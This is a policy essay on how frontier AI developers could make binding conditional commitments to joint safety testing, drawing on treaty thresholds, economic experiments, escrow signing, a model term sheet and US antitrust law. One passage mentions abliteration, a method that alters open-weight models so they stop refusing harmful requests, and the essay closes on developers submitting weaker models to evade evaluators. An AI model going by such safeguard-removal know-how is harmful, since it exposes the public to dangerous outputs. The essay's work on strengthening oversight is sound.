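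Smaller developers worry about who will write the rules. In September 2026 Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. Cohere signed the Paris call two months later. That is consistent with his position, although the call requires little of its signatories.

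AI Central's opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* makes a related argument about the White House Accord. The leading laboratories already have safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so the accord requires little new from them. If the accord's measures become law, the signatories will already comply, while smaller companies and developers of open models will have to build everything from scratch. AI Central adds that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has called the laboratories' safety campaign a way to lock out competitors.

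This concern is reasonable because testing costs don't shrink with a company's revenue. A bill of 3 million is 15% of revenue for a company that earns 20 million a year, but 0.015% for one that earns 20 billion. However, the argument holds only if the accord's measures become compulsory or customers insist on them. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* is more favourable to the accord, partly because companies can choose their own auditors and the government doesn't have to license them.

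Small developers can also suffer from being left out. Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models, and that companies working with open models are unsure whether they could submit them for the government's review. Under SAFA's plans, many open-model developers would avoid the cost of the first evaluations, but some in the industry fear that these developers would struggle to help set the standards.

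SAFA's founders could reduce both problems by charging fees in proportion to revenue, letting any developer volunteer for the tests, and giving companies below the capability threshold a vote on the standards. Public oversight would help too. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. A few leading developers can test their own models together without anyone's permission, but they have a much weaker claim to write rules for companies that had no say in them.

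### Chinese developers and openly released models

No Chinese developer is in any of the three arrangements, yet Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release models not far behind the best American ones. Nolan describes these Chinese models as the ones that worry Washington most. They are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download and run it. The American review framework appears to leave out open-weight models.

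Organisers who set the minimum as a share of the industry have to say which developers the industry includes. If the total includes Chinese developers, American companies may be unable to reach a high threshold on their own. If it leaves them out, a programme with 90% of the "industry" may still miss some of the most capable models.

Once a model's weights are public, evaluators can test it without its developer's consent, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen models. They can run it for as long as they like and remove its safeguards. The Paris declaration mentions one way to do this, abliteration, which alters a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Since any user could remove the safeguards too, a test that leaves them in place can greatly understate the danger. Evaluators can also test a closed model that is on sale, but only through a service that its developer can change or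 withdraw.

Models with released weights can replace some members when the aim is to find a common flaw. In the earlier example, where two of six models shared a flaw, testing four gave a 93% chance of finding it. If four developers join and one of the two outsiders releases its weights, the evaluator can test five models and is certain to find the flaw. With three members and one released model, the chance is again 93%, provided the tested models are no more or less likely than the others to have the flaw.

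Testing outsiders' models also makes it less attractive to stay out. Suppose bad publicity accounts for 1 of the 3 that a developer loses by joining. If the evaluator also publishes the faults it finds in outsiders' released models, an outsider suffers that loss anyway, so joining adds a loss of only 2. In the original six-developer example, this is still more than the 1 it gains from its own participation, so it may need another reason to join.

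However, these tests come too late to prevent a dangerous release, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The evaluator also learns nothing about the developer's unreleased models, private incident reports or internal supervision. Organisers should therefore not count a developer towards the participation threshold just because evaluators can test its released model. Such a developer hasn't agreed to delay a launch or fix what the evaluator finds, so its rivals would still be at a disadvantage if they joined.

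## Have participation thresholds worked in treaties and experiments?

Many treaties have participation thresholds, and economists have tested similar rules on groups of students. In both settings, thresholds have helped agreements start. They have done less to bring in those who want to stay outside. In the experiments, people often refused to join a group that let others benefit without contributing.

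### The ozone and climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under *Article 16*, as published by the UN's environment programme (UNEP), the treaty would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven countries or regional organisations had ratified it by then. Together they had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of these chemicals. They met both conditions in time, according to a note to the treaty on the legal website Qanoon.

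Eleven is a small number of countries, so the required share of consumption was probably the harder condition to meet. The negotiators based it on consumption in 1986, before the treaty existed, so no country could later change its share by using more or less of the chemicals.

The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, argue that these restrictions enforced the treaty's limits. A country that loses more from the restrictions than it gains by free-riding will want to join, provided it is confident that others will too.

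The threshold protected the first countries to ratify from bearing the costs alone, and the trade restrictions gave the others a reason to follow. The two also reinforced each other, because losing trade with two-thirds of the market costs far more than losing trade with a few small countries.

In the six-developer example, an outsider would be 2 worse off by joining once the programme is running. Suppose each member's participation also makes every outsider 0.6 worse off, perhaps because some customers begin to insist on the common test. With three members, an outsider's loss from this would be 1.8, which is less than 2, so it would not join. With four members, the loss would be 2.4, so the fifth developer would join, and then the sixth, which means a threshold of four would produce a programme of six.

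The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had a similar double condition but no comparable trade restrictions. According to the United Nations treaty record, at least 55 countries had to ratify it, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Countries adopted the protocol in December 1997, and it entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years later.

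Much of the delay came after the United States withdrew its support in 2001. The United States had produced about 36% of the group's 1990 emissions. That left about 64%, so any country with more than about 9% could now keep the others below 55%. Before the withdrawal, a country would have needed more than 45% to do this, and none had that much. Russia had 17%, so its ratification became vital, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. The number of countries was no longer an obstacle, as the protocol had 128 parties when Russia ratified in November 2004, according to Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005* (2004).

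fDi Intelligence's *Russia gets closer to Kyoto* describes what Russia stood to gain. Its emissions had fallen with the decline of Soviet-era industry, so it could benefit considerably from carbon credits. The article also connects President Putin's warmer attitude to the protocol with Russia's natural gas and its progress towards membership of the World Trade Organization.

Russia would have received the credits under the treaty's own terms even if its ratification had not been pivotal. Help with joining the World Trade Organization would have been a side payment, the kind the last developer to sign might demand. But a single trade-press article is weak evidence of a bargain. Russia clearly had the power to hold out, but it is much less clear how much it obtained by doing so.

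The Kyoto Protocol's threshold let countries ratify without having to act before enough others had agreed. It also allowed the protocol to take effect without the largest emitter, because it was based on a share of emissions and not on a list of required countries like the one in the nuclear test-ban treaty. But it could not make hold-outs join. Australia ratified only in December 2007, nearly three years after the protocol took effect, according to *Kyoto Protocol Status of Ratification* (2010), and the United States never did.

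Both treaties had a double threshold, so the threshold alone cannot explain why Montreal did better. Its trade restrictions are a plausible explanation. But replacing a few industrial chemicals is also much easier than cutting fossil fuel use, and two treaties are too few to separate these causes.

### Groups that can leave someone out

Experiments make it easier to isolate the effect of a threshold, because the researchers set the gains and losses. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, put students in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common pool. Each point in the pool gave each player 0.4 points in some sessions and 0.65 in others.

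Before contributing, players could volunteer for a binding commitment to contribute all their points. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered, and each could still veto the commitment. At the lower return, three volunteers were enough to make it profitable. Each would end the round with about 23.3 points after sharing a small running cost, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. But the fourth player, who had not volunteered, could keep all 20 points and end with 44.

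If players cared only about their own points, three volunteers should always have accepted. They did so only 23% of the time.

| Number of volunteers | Arrangement accepted, lower return | Arrangement accepted, higher return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 2 | 3% | 38% |
| 3 | 23% | 37% |
| 4 | 69% | 91% |

Groups that had at least one volunteer formed a binding arrangement 43% of the time at the lower return and 61% at the higher one. Most of these arrangements included all four players. Kosfeld and his co-authors attribute this to fairness, saying that people did not want to bind themselves while someone else benefited without contributing. They see the same attitude in the politics of the Kyoto Protocol. In 2006, for instance, a Dutch government advisory council recommended against sticking too tightly to the protocol's requirements, partly because large countries such as the United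 States had not ratified it.

The option to form an arrangement still raised average contributions at the lower return, from 5.0 to 10.6 points. At the higher return, contributions rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, which could be due to chance. Groups at the higher return that failed to form an arrangement contributed 8.5 points on average, less than the 12.4 in groups that never had the option. A failed attempt may therefore damage voluntary cooperation, although the difference was only marginally significant and the groups that failed may have been less cooperative to begin with.

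McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, ran an experiment that is closer to the six-developer example. In groups of six, each player could pay 10 to contribute one unit, which gave everyone an average of 4.5. The players first voted on how many members an agreement would need, and could see each other's votes. The most popular number became the threshold. Players then decided one by one whether to join, knowing the choices already made.

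In half of the groups, all six contributions were useful, and these groups formed an agreement in 85% of rounds. In the other half, only the first three contributions had value, so the group did best when three players contributed and the other three did not. These groups formed an agreement in 47.5% of rounds.

In 31 of the 59 rounds where the players chose a threshold of three, they failed to reach it. In 18 of those rounds, the agreement failed because someone who had voted for that threshold then refused to join. A member of a three-person agreement ended the round with 13.5 and an outsider with 23.5, while everyone ended with 10 if there was no agreement. McEvoy and colleagues suggest that some people were happy to see others form a small group but would rather have no agreement than be members themselves.

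Some groups went further to avoid unequal results, choosing a threshold of six in about a quarter of the rounds where three contributions were enough. If everyone then joined, each player ended with 13.5, the same as a member of a three-person agreement, and three of the six contributions of 10 produced no extra benefit. A later version of the study, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, reports the same contrast between agreements that need everyone and those that need only some.

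Fairness may not be the whole explanation. In both experiments the same people stayed together for 20 rounds, so a player could refuse to join in one round to pressure the others into joining in the next. The samples were also small. McEvoy and colleagues had six groups in each half of the experiment, and rounds played by the same group are not independent evidence.

Even so, these results are a serious objection to a threshold of four in the six-developer programme. The earlier estimate of about a 90% chance of success assumes that four willing developers won't mind leaving two outside. If resentment halved that chance, the average total gain would fall from 10.8 to 5.4, only slightly more than the 4.7 for a threshold of six. Organisers who choose four therefore have another reason to reserve some of the benefits for members.

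### Refund bonuses

Players in these experiments lost nothing if an arrangement failed to form, but many arrangements still failed. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested whether a refund bonus helped groups of ten students fund imaginary projects. Each project cost 300 experimental dollars. Each player privately learned what the project was worth to them, between 20 and 100 dollars, and the group's values always added up to well above 300. The group had two minutes to make pledges, which everyone could see as they came in.

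Groups funded 43.5% of the projects when contributors to unfunded projects received only a refund. They funded 60.5% when those contributors also received a bonus of 20% of their pledge, and 67.0% when only pledges made in the first minute earned the bonus. The difference between the two bonuses was not statistically significant.

Cason and colleagues found that projects without a bonus often failed because they started slowly. People were less likely to pledge in the second minute if others had pledged little in the first. A bonus available throughout the two minutes fixed this, but it led people to wait until the last few seconds, and they sometimes misjudged what the others would do. In 94% of these campaigns, the group at some point needed just one more person to complete the funding, but only 60.5% succeeded. The early bonus reduced this waiting and cost the sponsor less.

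In theory, the bonus should have prevented situations in which everybody expects failure. It seems to have done that, since failed projects came much closer to their target, but a third of the projects with the early bonus still failed. A 10% bonus worked less well than a 20% one.

For a testing programme, this suggests paying the bonus only to developers that sign early, perhaps in the first month. The bonus of 0.5 in the six-developer example is about 17% of the cost of joining, close to the 20% in the experiment. However, the students could make up for one person's small pledge by giving more themselves, while developers can't make up for another developer's refusal to have its model tested.

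In an earlier experiment, Cason and Zubrickas found that bonuses substantially increased success when people could choose between several projects. AI developers face a similar choice between several overlapping agreements. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025), in *Signaling Quality*, show that a bonus can also be a sign of a good project, because a sponsor that expects success is less worried about having to pay. A foundation that offered AI developers a bonus might persuade them that it expected enough of them to join.

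### When nobody knows how much is enough

In all these experiments, the players knew how many people or how much money they needed. Barrett and Dannenberg studied what happens when players don't know the threshold. Their threshold represented a natural danger, such as a level of warming that causes a catastrophe, rather than a number negotiators had written into an agreement.

The experiment divided 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each, and every chip contributed gave each member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The players could propose a group target and make individual pledges, but neither was binding.

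Ten groups knew both the threshold and the loss, and eight of them reached the threshold. Another ten knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all of them reached it. In the other 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and none avoided the catastrophe. These groups contributed fewer than 80 chips on average, about half of what they had pledged.

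With a known threshold, each person's contribution can decide whether the group reaches it. If the other nine have contributed 15 chips each, the tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and save €15. An unknown threshold turns the problem back into a prisoner's dilemma, because each chip between 100 and 200 reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip also brings each of them a direct benefit of €0.05. The whole group would gain €2 from the chip, but the person paying €1 for it would lose €0.80.

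The effect of a threshold depends on how uncertain it is. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg) found that groups tended to cooperate when the range of possible thresholds was narrow and to fail when it was wide. An uncertain threshold may also be better than none. In a related experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) found that people contributed more when they faced an uncertain threshold than when they faced only gradual harm, though perhaps not enough to avoid the danger.

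A participation threshold avoids much of this problem because the organisers choose the number and publish it. But developers can still be unsure whether they have reached it, especially if it is a share of computing power, which they have to estimate. A developer that isn't sure its signature will make the difference has less reason to sign. This is a reason to define the threshold as a simple count of developers.

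A natural threshold has one advantage over a written one: nobody can waive it. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when countries know where the threshold is. The members of a testing programme, by contrast, might continue with fewer developers than their own rules require.

A group can miss even a clear threshold because of one person. In both groups that knew the threshold and missed it, a single player contributed much less than promised. A programme with exactly the minimum number of developers would be just as vulnerable to one developer doing the same.

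### Would AI developers behave in the same way?

AI developers should find it easier to cooperate because there are few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly. Changes in their ranks and secrecy about what they do should make cooperation harder. Large stakes could either help or hinder it.

The experimental groups had between four and ten members, closer to the number of frontier developers than to the membership of a world treaty. In a small group, each developer is more likely to be pivotal and can negotiate directly with the others, but is also harder to replace. In the earlier example, the largest of the six developers had 40% of the industry's computing power. If the programme required 55% and that developer withdrew, as the United States did from the Kyoto Protocol, the other five would have 60% between them, and four of those five could each block the programme alone.

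Repetition helped in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment. At the lower return, groups with four volunteers accepted the arrangement 69% of the time overall, but 94% in the last five rounds. But in Cason and colleagues' experiment, success became less common over time as people increasingly left their pledges to the last few seconds. Developers may also get only one or two attempts a year, rather than 20 in two hours, and a failed attempt could make the next one harder. This is another reason to begin with a small first stage.

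The students had little at stake. Those in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment earned about €24 each on average, whereas a delayed launch could cost a developer millions. Company directors might care less about fairness than students, since shareholders would expect them to accept a profitable agreement even if a rival gained more. But an outsider's gain in the experiments took nothing from the members, while a rival developer that stays out can take customers from members waiting for their tests. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to reject an agreement that leaves out a close rival, and they may do so more often than the students did.

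Another difference is that the ranking of AI developers changes. McEvoy and colleagues tested groups in which three players gained 5 from each contribution and three gained 4. These groups formed agreements about as often as groups with equal gains, but the difference in gains was small and stayed the same throughout. A developer that expects to take the lead in three months has a reason to delay signing that none of the students had. The treaties dealt with changing shares by using figures from a fixed year. Montreal's 1986 figures were still useful in 1989, but a ranking of AI developers from three years ago could omit one of today's leaders.

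The most important difference is that AI developers could cheat in secret, while players in these experiments could not. In the main experiments by Kosfeld and colleagues and by McEvoy and colleagues, anyone who joined a binding agreement had to contribute. Kosfeld and colleagues also ran a version in which members could break their promise but were always caught and penalised. Players learned more slowly in that version, but the results were otherwise similar. An AI developer, by contrast, could sign an agreement, give the evaluator a weaker model than the one it uses internally, and still count towards the threshold. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about whether developers would sign, but almost none about whether they would keep their promises.

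## How is a conditional commitment written so that it binds?

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute published an essay about AI systems that might one day design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in that essay that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Nobody could enforce this as a conditional commitment, because "we expect" is only a forecast of what the company would do. The statement also doesn't specify how many rivals would have to slow down, by what date, or who would judge whether they had. Anthropic accepted that a credible pause needs rules on what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes, and a testing agreement needs similar rules.

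### Signing through an escrow agent

Developers could put these rules in one document and sign it through an escrow agent, a neutral party such as a bank or law firm that holds papers and money until an agreed event occurs. No AI testing programme appears to have tried this. The procedure would have five steps:

1. The organisers write down which models the agreement covers and what each developer has to do.
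2. Each developer that wants to join signs the document privately and pays the agent a deposit or its first fee.
3. At the deadline, the agent counts the signatures and announces only whether there are enough.
4. If there are, the agent shows every signatory the full list, and the duties begin for all of them on the same day.
5. If there are too few, the agent returns the money and destroys the documents, and nobody has any duties.

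The event that makes a test due needs the most careful definition, because a developer could avoid the test by calling its new model a "preview" or by using it only inside the company. The document should name a specific event, for instance the first time anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the model is called. It also needs a separate trigger for general use inside the company.

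Signatures also have to be irrevocable until the deadline, because other developers can't rely much on a signature that can be withdrawn on the last afternoon. Under American contract law, a company can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, so the document should say that signatures are irrevocable. The organisers should also give each developer something in return, because courts often won't enforce a promise given for nothing. Even a small payment may be enough.

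The agent should not be the evaluator, because the evaluator would earn fees if the programme went ahead. The agent's announcement should also reveal as little as possible. If the threshold is four and the agent announces that too few developers signed, a signatory learns that at most two others did, but not which ones. In a programme for only two developers, a signatory would learn from the same announcement that its rival had refused.

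Duties that start on the same day for every member can still burden some more than others. Suppose the duties begin on 1 June. One developer released its new model in May, and another plans to release one in mid-June. The second is delayed immediately, while the first may have nothing to test for six months. The organisers could reduce this unfairness by testing every member's best existing model in the first round.

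A deposit can discourage members from leaving, but it does nothing about developers that never sign. In the six-developer example, a member gains 2 by leaving if the others carry on, so it has no reason to leave if it would forfeit a deposit worth more than 2. If the forfeited money went to the other members or the evaluator, they would profit from accusing somebody of a breach, so it should go elsewhere. American courts can refuse to enforce a forfeit that far exceeds a reasonable estimate of the harm, so the organisers should record how they chose the sum.

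### Secret or public, together or one at a time

Secret signing helps when developers are tempted to free-ride. In the six-developer example, a developer that could see four signatures would rather stay out, and one that could see exactly three would know that the programme depended on it and could demand concessions. Secret signing hides the number of signatures, so no developer knows whether it is in either position. But the developers also can't coordinate, and if each decides independently, the programme starts only about 27% of the time.

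In theory, public signing in a fixed order would always succeed. The first two developers would refuse, knowing that the programme would then need all of the last four to sign and that each would gain 1 by doing so. The order would therefore decide who paid, which people may resent. But in McEvoy and colleagues' experiment, students who joined one at a time often missed a threshold of three. Without a fixed order, developers would probably wait until the last minute, as the students in Cason and colleagues' experiment did.

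If developers are willing and only lack trust, public pledges are better. Each signature reassures the others, and nobody gains by staying out.

One developer can also act first and invite others to match it, which needs no negotiation and lets them see how the arrangement works. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Anthropic did this in September 2026, when it committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for the rest of the industry. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators two months later.

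However, an unconditional first move can weaken the others' reasons to join. Suppose one of the six developers takes the tests whatever happens. Each of the other five then gains 1 without taking them. If three of the five joined, each of the three would gain 4 and give up 3, leaving the same net gain of 1 as if none had joined. At least four would have to join for each of them to gain more than that. The first mover would do better to set a condition, such as taking the tests for six months and then stopping unless three others have joined. If the others believed it would stop, they would expect to lose their free benefit by refusing.

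### A model term sheet

The terms below are an illustration, not a draft contract. They assume six frontier developers and a sponsor that pays for preparing the tests.

| Term | Illustrative provision |
|---|---|
| Parties | Six listed developers may sign. Others may join later on the same terms |
| Threshold | Four signatures |
| Deadline | 31 March 2027. No signatory may withdraw before then. Duties begin on 1 June |
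| Models covered | First round: each member's best model on sale. Afterwards: each more capable model, before outsiders can use it or the company puts it into general internal use |
| Access | 20 business days for the evaluator, with safety filters on and off. The developer chooses its own release date after that |
| Publication | The evaluator reports common flaws without naming developers, and publishes averages only when they include at least five |
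| Confidentiality | Members do not tell each other their prices, customers, training plans or release dates |
| Cost shares | The sponsor pays 10 million for preparation. Each member pays 1 million per model, the first million in advance. The agent returns it if fewer than four sign |
| Exit notice | 90 days in writing. A departing member completes any test already under way, and forfeits its deposit if it leaves in the first year |

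The five-member minimum for averages follows a former US government rule for business surveys. If there were only four members, the evaluator could still test their models and warn them about flaws.

The agreement obliges a developer to take the tests but not to pass them, so a member could still release a model that did badly. Leaving release decisions out of the agreement makes it easier for developers to sign, and competition law is another reason to leave them out.

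### Who could enforce it

Developers could put these terms into several legal forms, which differ mainly in who can act when a developer breaks its word.

| Form | Who could enforce it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Consumer-protection authorities, if the pledge was deceptive | An order to stop the deception, with penalties for disobeying it |
| Contract between developers | Any other member | Damages, an agreed sum or, less often, a court order to take the test |
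| Separate contracts with one evaluator | The evaluator, and other developers if the contracts give them that right | The same |
| Membership rules of a standards body | The body | A fine, loss of certification or expulsion |
| Statutory duty | A government agency or prosecutors | Fines, suspension of development or criminal penalties |

A public pledge is the weakest form of commitment, but it can have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American companies that deceive consumers, and many states have similar laws. In 2012 the FTC settled a case against Facebook over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement. If a developer broke a pledge to join "if enough others do", the FTC would have to show that enough others had joined, which is much easier if the pledge contains a number. It would also have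 to show that the promise mattered to customers.

Prosecutors may also take notice of voluntary promises. On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department published a memo on how it expects companies to handle AI. The memo cites the White House Accord on the need for rigorous internal controls, according to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026). The department also said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI, so the memo does not replace an enforceable agreement.

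If the developers sign a contract with each other, they can sue a member that breaks it. But they would struggle to prove how much money they lost because a rival skipped a safety test, so they have good reason to agree on a deposit in advance.

If each developer signs a separate contract with the evaluator, the evaluator may be the only party able to sue. It may not want to, because it depends on the developers for access and perhaps for fees. The contracts could let the other developers enforce them too, but they would then look more like a single agreement among rivals.

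A standards body can act faster than a court, but its penalties matter only if members need to belong. The law requires most American brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, the body SAFA is modelled on, whereas a developer expelled from SAFA could apparently keep selling its models. Expelling a large developer could also cost the body part of its income. The Straits Times reports that Demis Hassabis, whose proposal led to SAFA, expected most of such a body's funding to come from industry.

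A statutory duty applies whether or not developers volunteer, so those it covers need no participation threshold. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft bill from that month that would have required the largest frontier developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Those penalties may not deter a very large company. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $1.15 billion in three weeks. If launching three weeks early without the audit raised that revenue by 2%, the company would gain $23 million and pay at most $21 million in penalties.

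The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, has a stronger sanction. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A new official would license independent organisations to assess developers. The bill's sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, but what they will do about AI is still unclear, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

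### Agreements to test and agreements to delay

A contract is no use if competition law forbids it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the motive, including agreements among rivals to restrict output. Felstead and Holland & Knight both warn that a court could see a joint slowdown in AI development as such an agreement.

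Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers could not rely on that.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes four legal versions of the same plan, which makes it a useful test case. In each, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety conditions. Felstead assesses the competition-law risk of each version roughly as follows.

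| Version | Why developers pause | Competition-law risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure, with each developer deciding alone | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | They have promised each other | High, because a court might condemn it automatically |
| Shared auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Lower, but one company's failed test still halts another's work |
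| Legal requirement | A statute obliges them | Small, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

An agreement to test is easier to defend than a joint pause, because each developer can still decide what to build and when to sell it. It also reveals flaws that a developer might not find alone. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares exchanging model vulnerabilities and incident reports to sharing information about cyber threats, which the Justice Department and the FTC said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It describes discussions of release timing and training investment as legally riskier.

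Testing and delay are hard to separate in practice. Each of the five companies in the earlier example would accept a three-week delay only if its rivals accepted it too, so the delay is part of the bargain. Felstead notices the same problem with pauses, because the commitments, checks and penalties that make an agreement work are also evidence that competitors agreed. The term sheet is meant to limit the risk by allowing only as much time as the tests need. A court might still call 20 business days a joint delay, but the developers could argue that it was a necessary part of a useful collaboration. They would find it much harder to defend a rule that no developer may release a model until every developer's model has passed.

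Having each developer sign a separate contract with the same evaluator doesn't remove the antitrust risk either. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City casino hotels that had used the same pricing software, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). One reason was that each hotel allegedly knew its rivals were also giving the software private data. Another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels a year earlier.

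Those cases concerned room prices, which courts watch far more closely than safety tests. But if a contract takes effect only when three rivals sign the same one, each developer clearly knows about the others. A conditional commitment is therefore harder to present as an independent decision than the American government's separate testing agreements with five developers.

### Do developers need an exemption?

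In September 2026 Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations between laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's statement concerned conversations about safety, so it doesn't settle whether a coordinated slowdown would need an exemption.

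The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, since both could protect them from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that on 17 September he said none had asked, and that the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

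Most of the competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. The Chamber asked them about coordinating the release of new capabilities, so their objections apply less strongly to testing. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition.

Antitrust guidance is currently scarce. In late 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry into new ones in February 2026, according to ProMarket. As of early December, they do not appear to have issued any for AI safety work.

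It is hard to tell how much safety work this uncertainty prevents. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum that, because of antitrust concerns, its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Comments to the two agencies from the International Center for Law & Economics cite a suggestion that similar concerns may limit joint work on unreleased models, since OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released ones in 2025. The companies' wish to protect trade secrets could explain that just as well. Four developers gave METR access to their internal models in 2026, so competition law has not stopped every kind of pooled assessment.

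Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would let two or more companies exchange information or help each other test for listed security risks without telling the government first. But they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before delaying or limiting a release together. In court, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for a security purpose. The department could still ask a judge to stop them if their actions were likely to increase the overall risk.

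The bill covers dangers such as help with biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of human control, but it would not protect a joint test for sycophancy. Its protection for sharing information also excludes boycotts, so members could not safely agree to make customers avoid developers that do not join. In *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, Kitson (2026) reported in September that the proposal was said to be part of a defence bill, but it does not appear to have become law. The Just Security article argues strongly for the proposal, and its writers' organisation advised the sponsors.

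Their case for legislation is that guidance from federal agencies can't prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law. The first such lawsuit was filed on 18 September, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. Much of their evidence is Amodei's essay and the other companies' same-day public replies. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The court does not appear to have ruled yet, but a developer that publicly invites rivals to match its commitments now has to consider that their replies may become evidence. Plaintiffs who win such cases can receive three times their losses.

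Organisers of a testing programme can get some antitrust protection without a new law. A company can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge it. Just Security objects that this often takes months, too long for an urgent threat. The delay matters less for a testing programme, which takes months to negotiate anyway. Participants in some joint research ventures can also notify the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits antitrust plaintiffs to recovering their actual losses. Just Security considers this of little use for informal contact between researchers, but a testing programme would have a written contract.

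The organisers could make a favourable letter a second condition of the agreement. If four developers had signed by the deadline but the department had not approved the plan, the escrow agent would return their money, as it would if too few had signed. The letter would not bind state authorities or private plaintiffs, though courts may find such guidance persuasive, according to Mondaq.

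## How can participants check that each developer is really taking part?

A developer can sign an agreement, pay its deposit and still not do what it promised. Suppose exactly four of the six developers join the programme, which costs each member 3 and gives every developer 1 for each member. One of the four submits an outdated model instead of its best one, so its participation benefits nobody. The three honest members now each get 3 and pay 3, so they gain nothing. The cheat also gets 3 but pays almost nothing, so it ends up about 2 better off than if it had taken part properly. The programme continues because it still appears to have four members.

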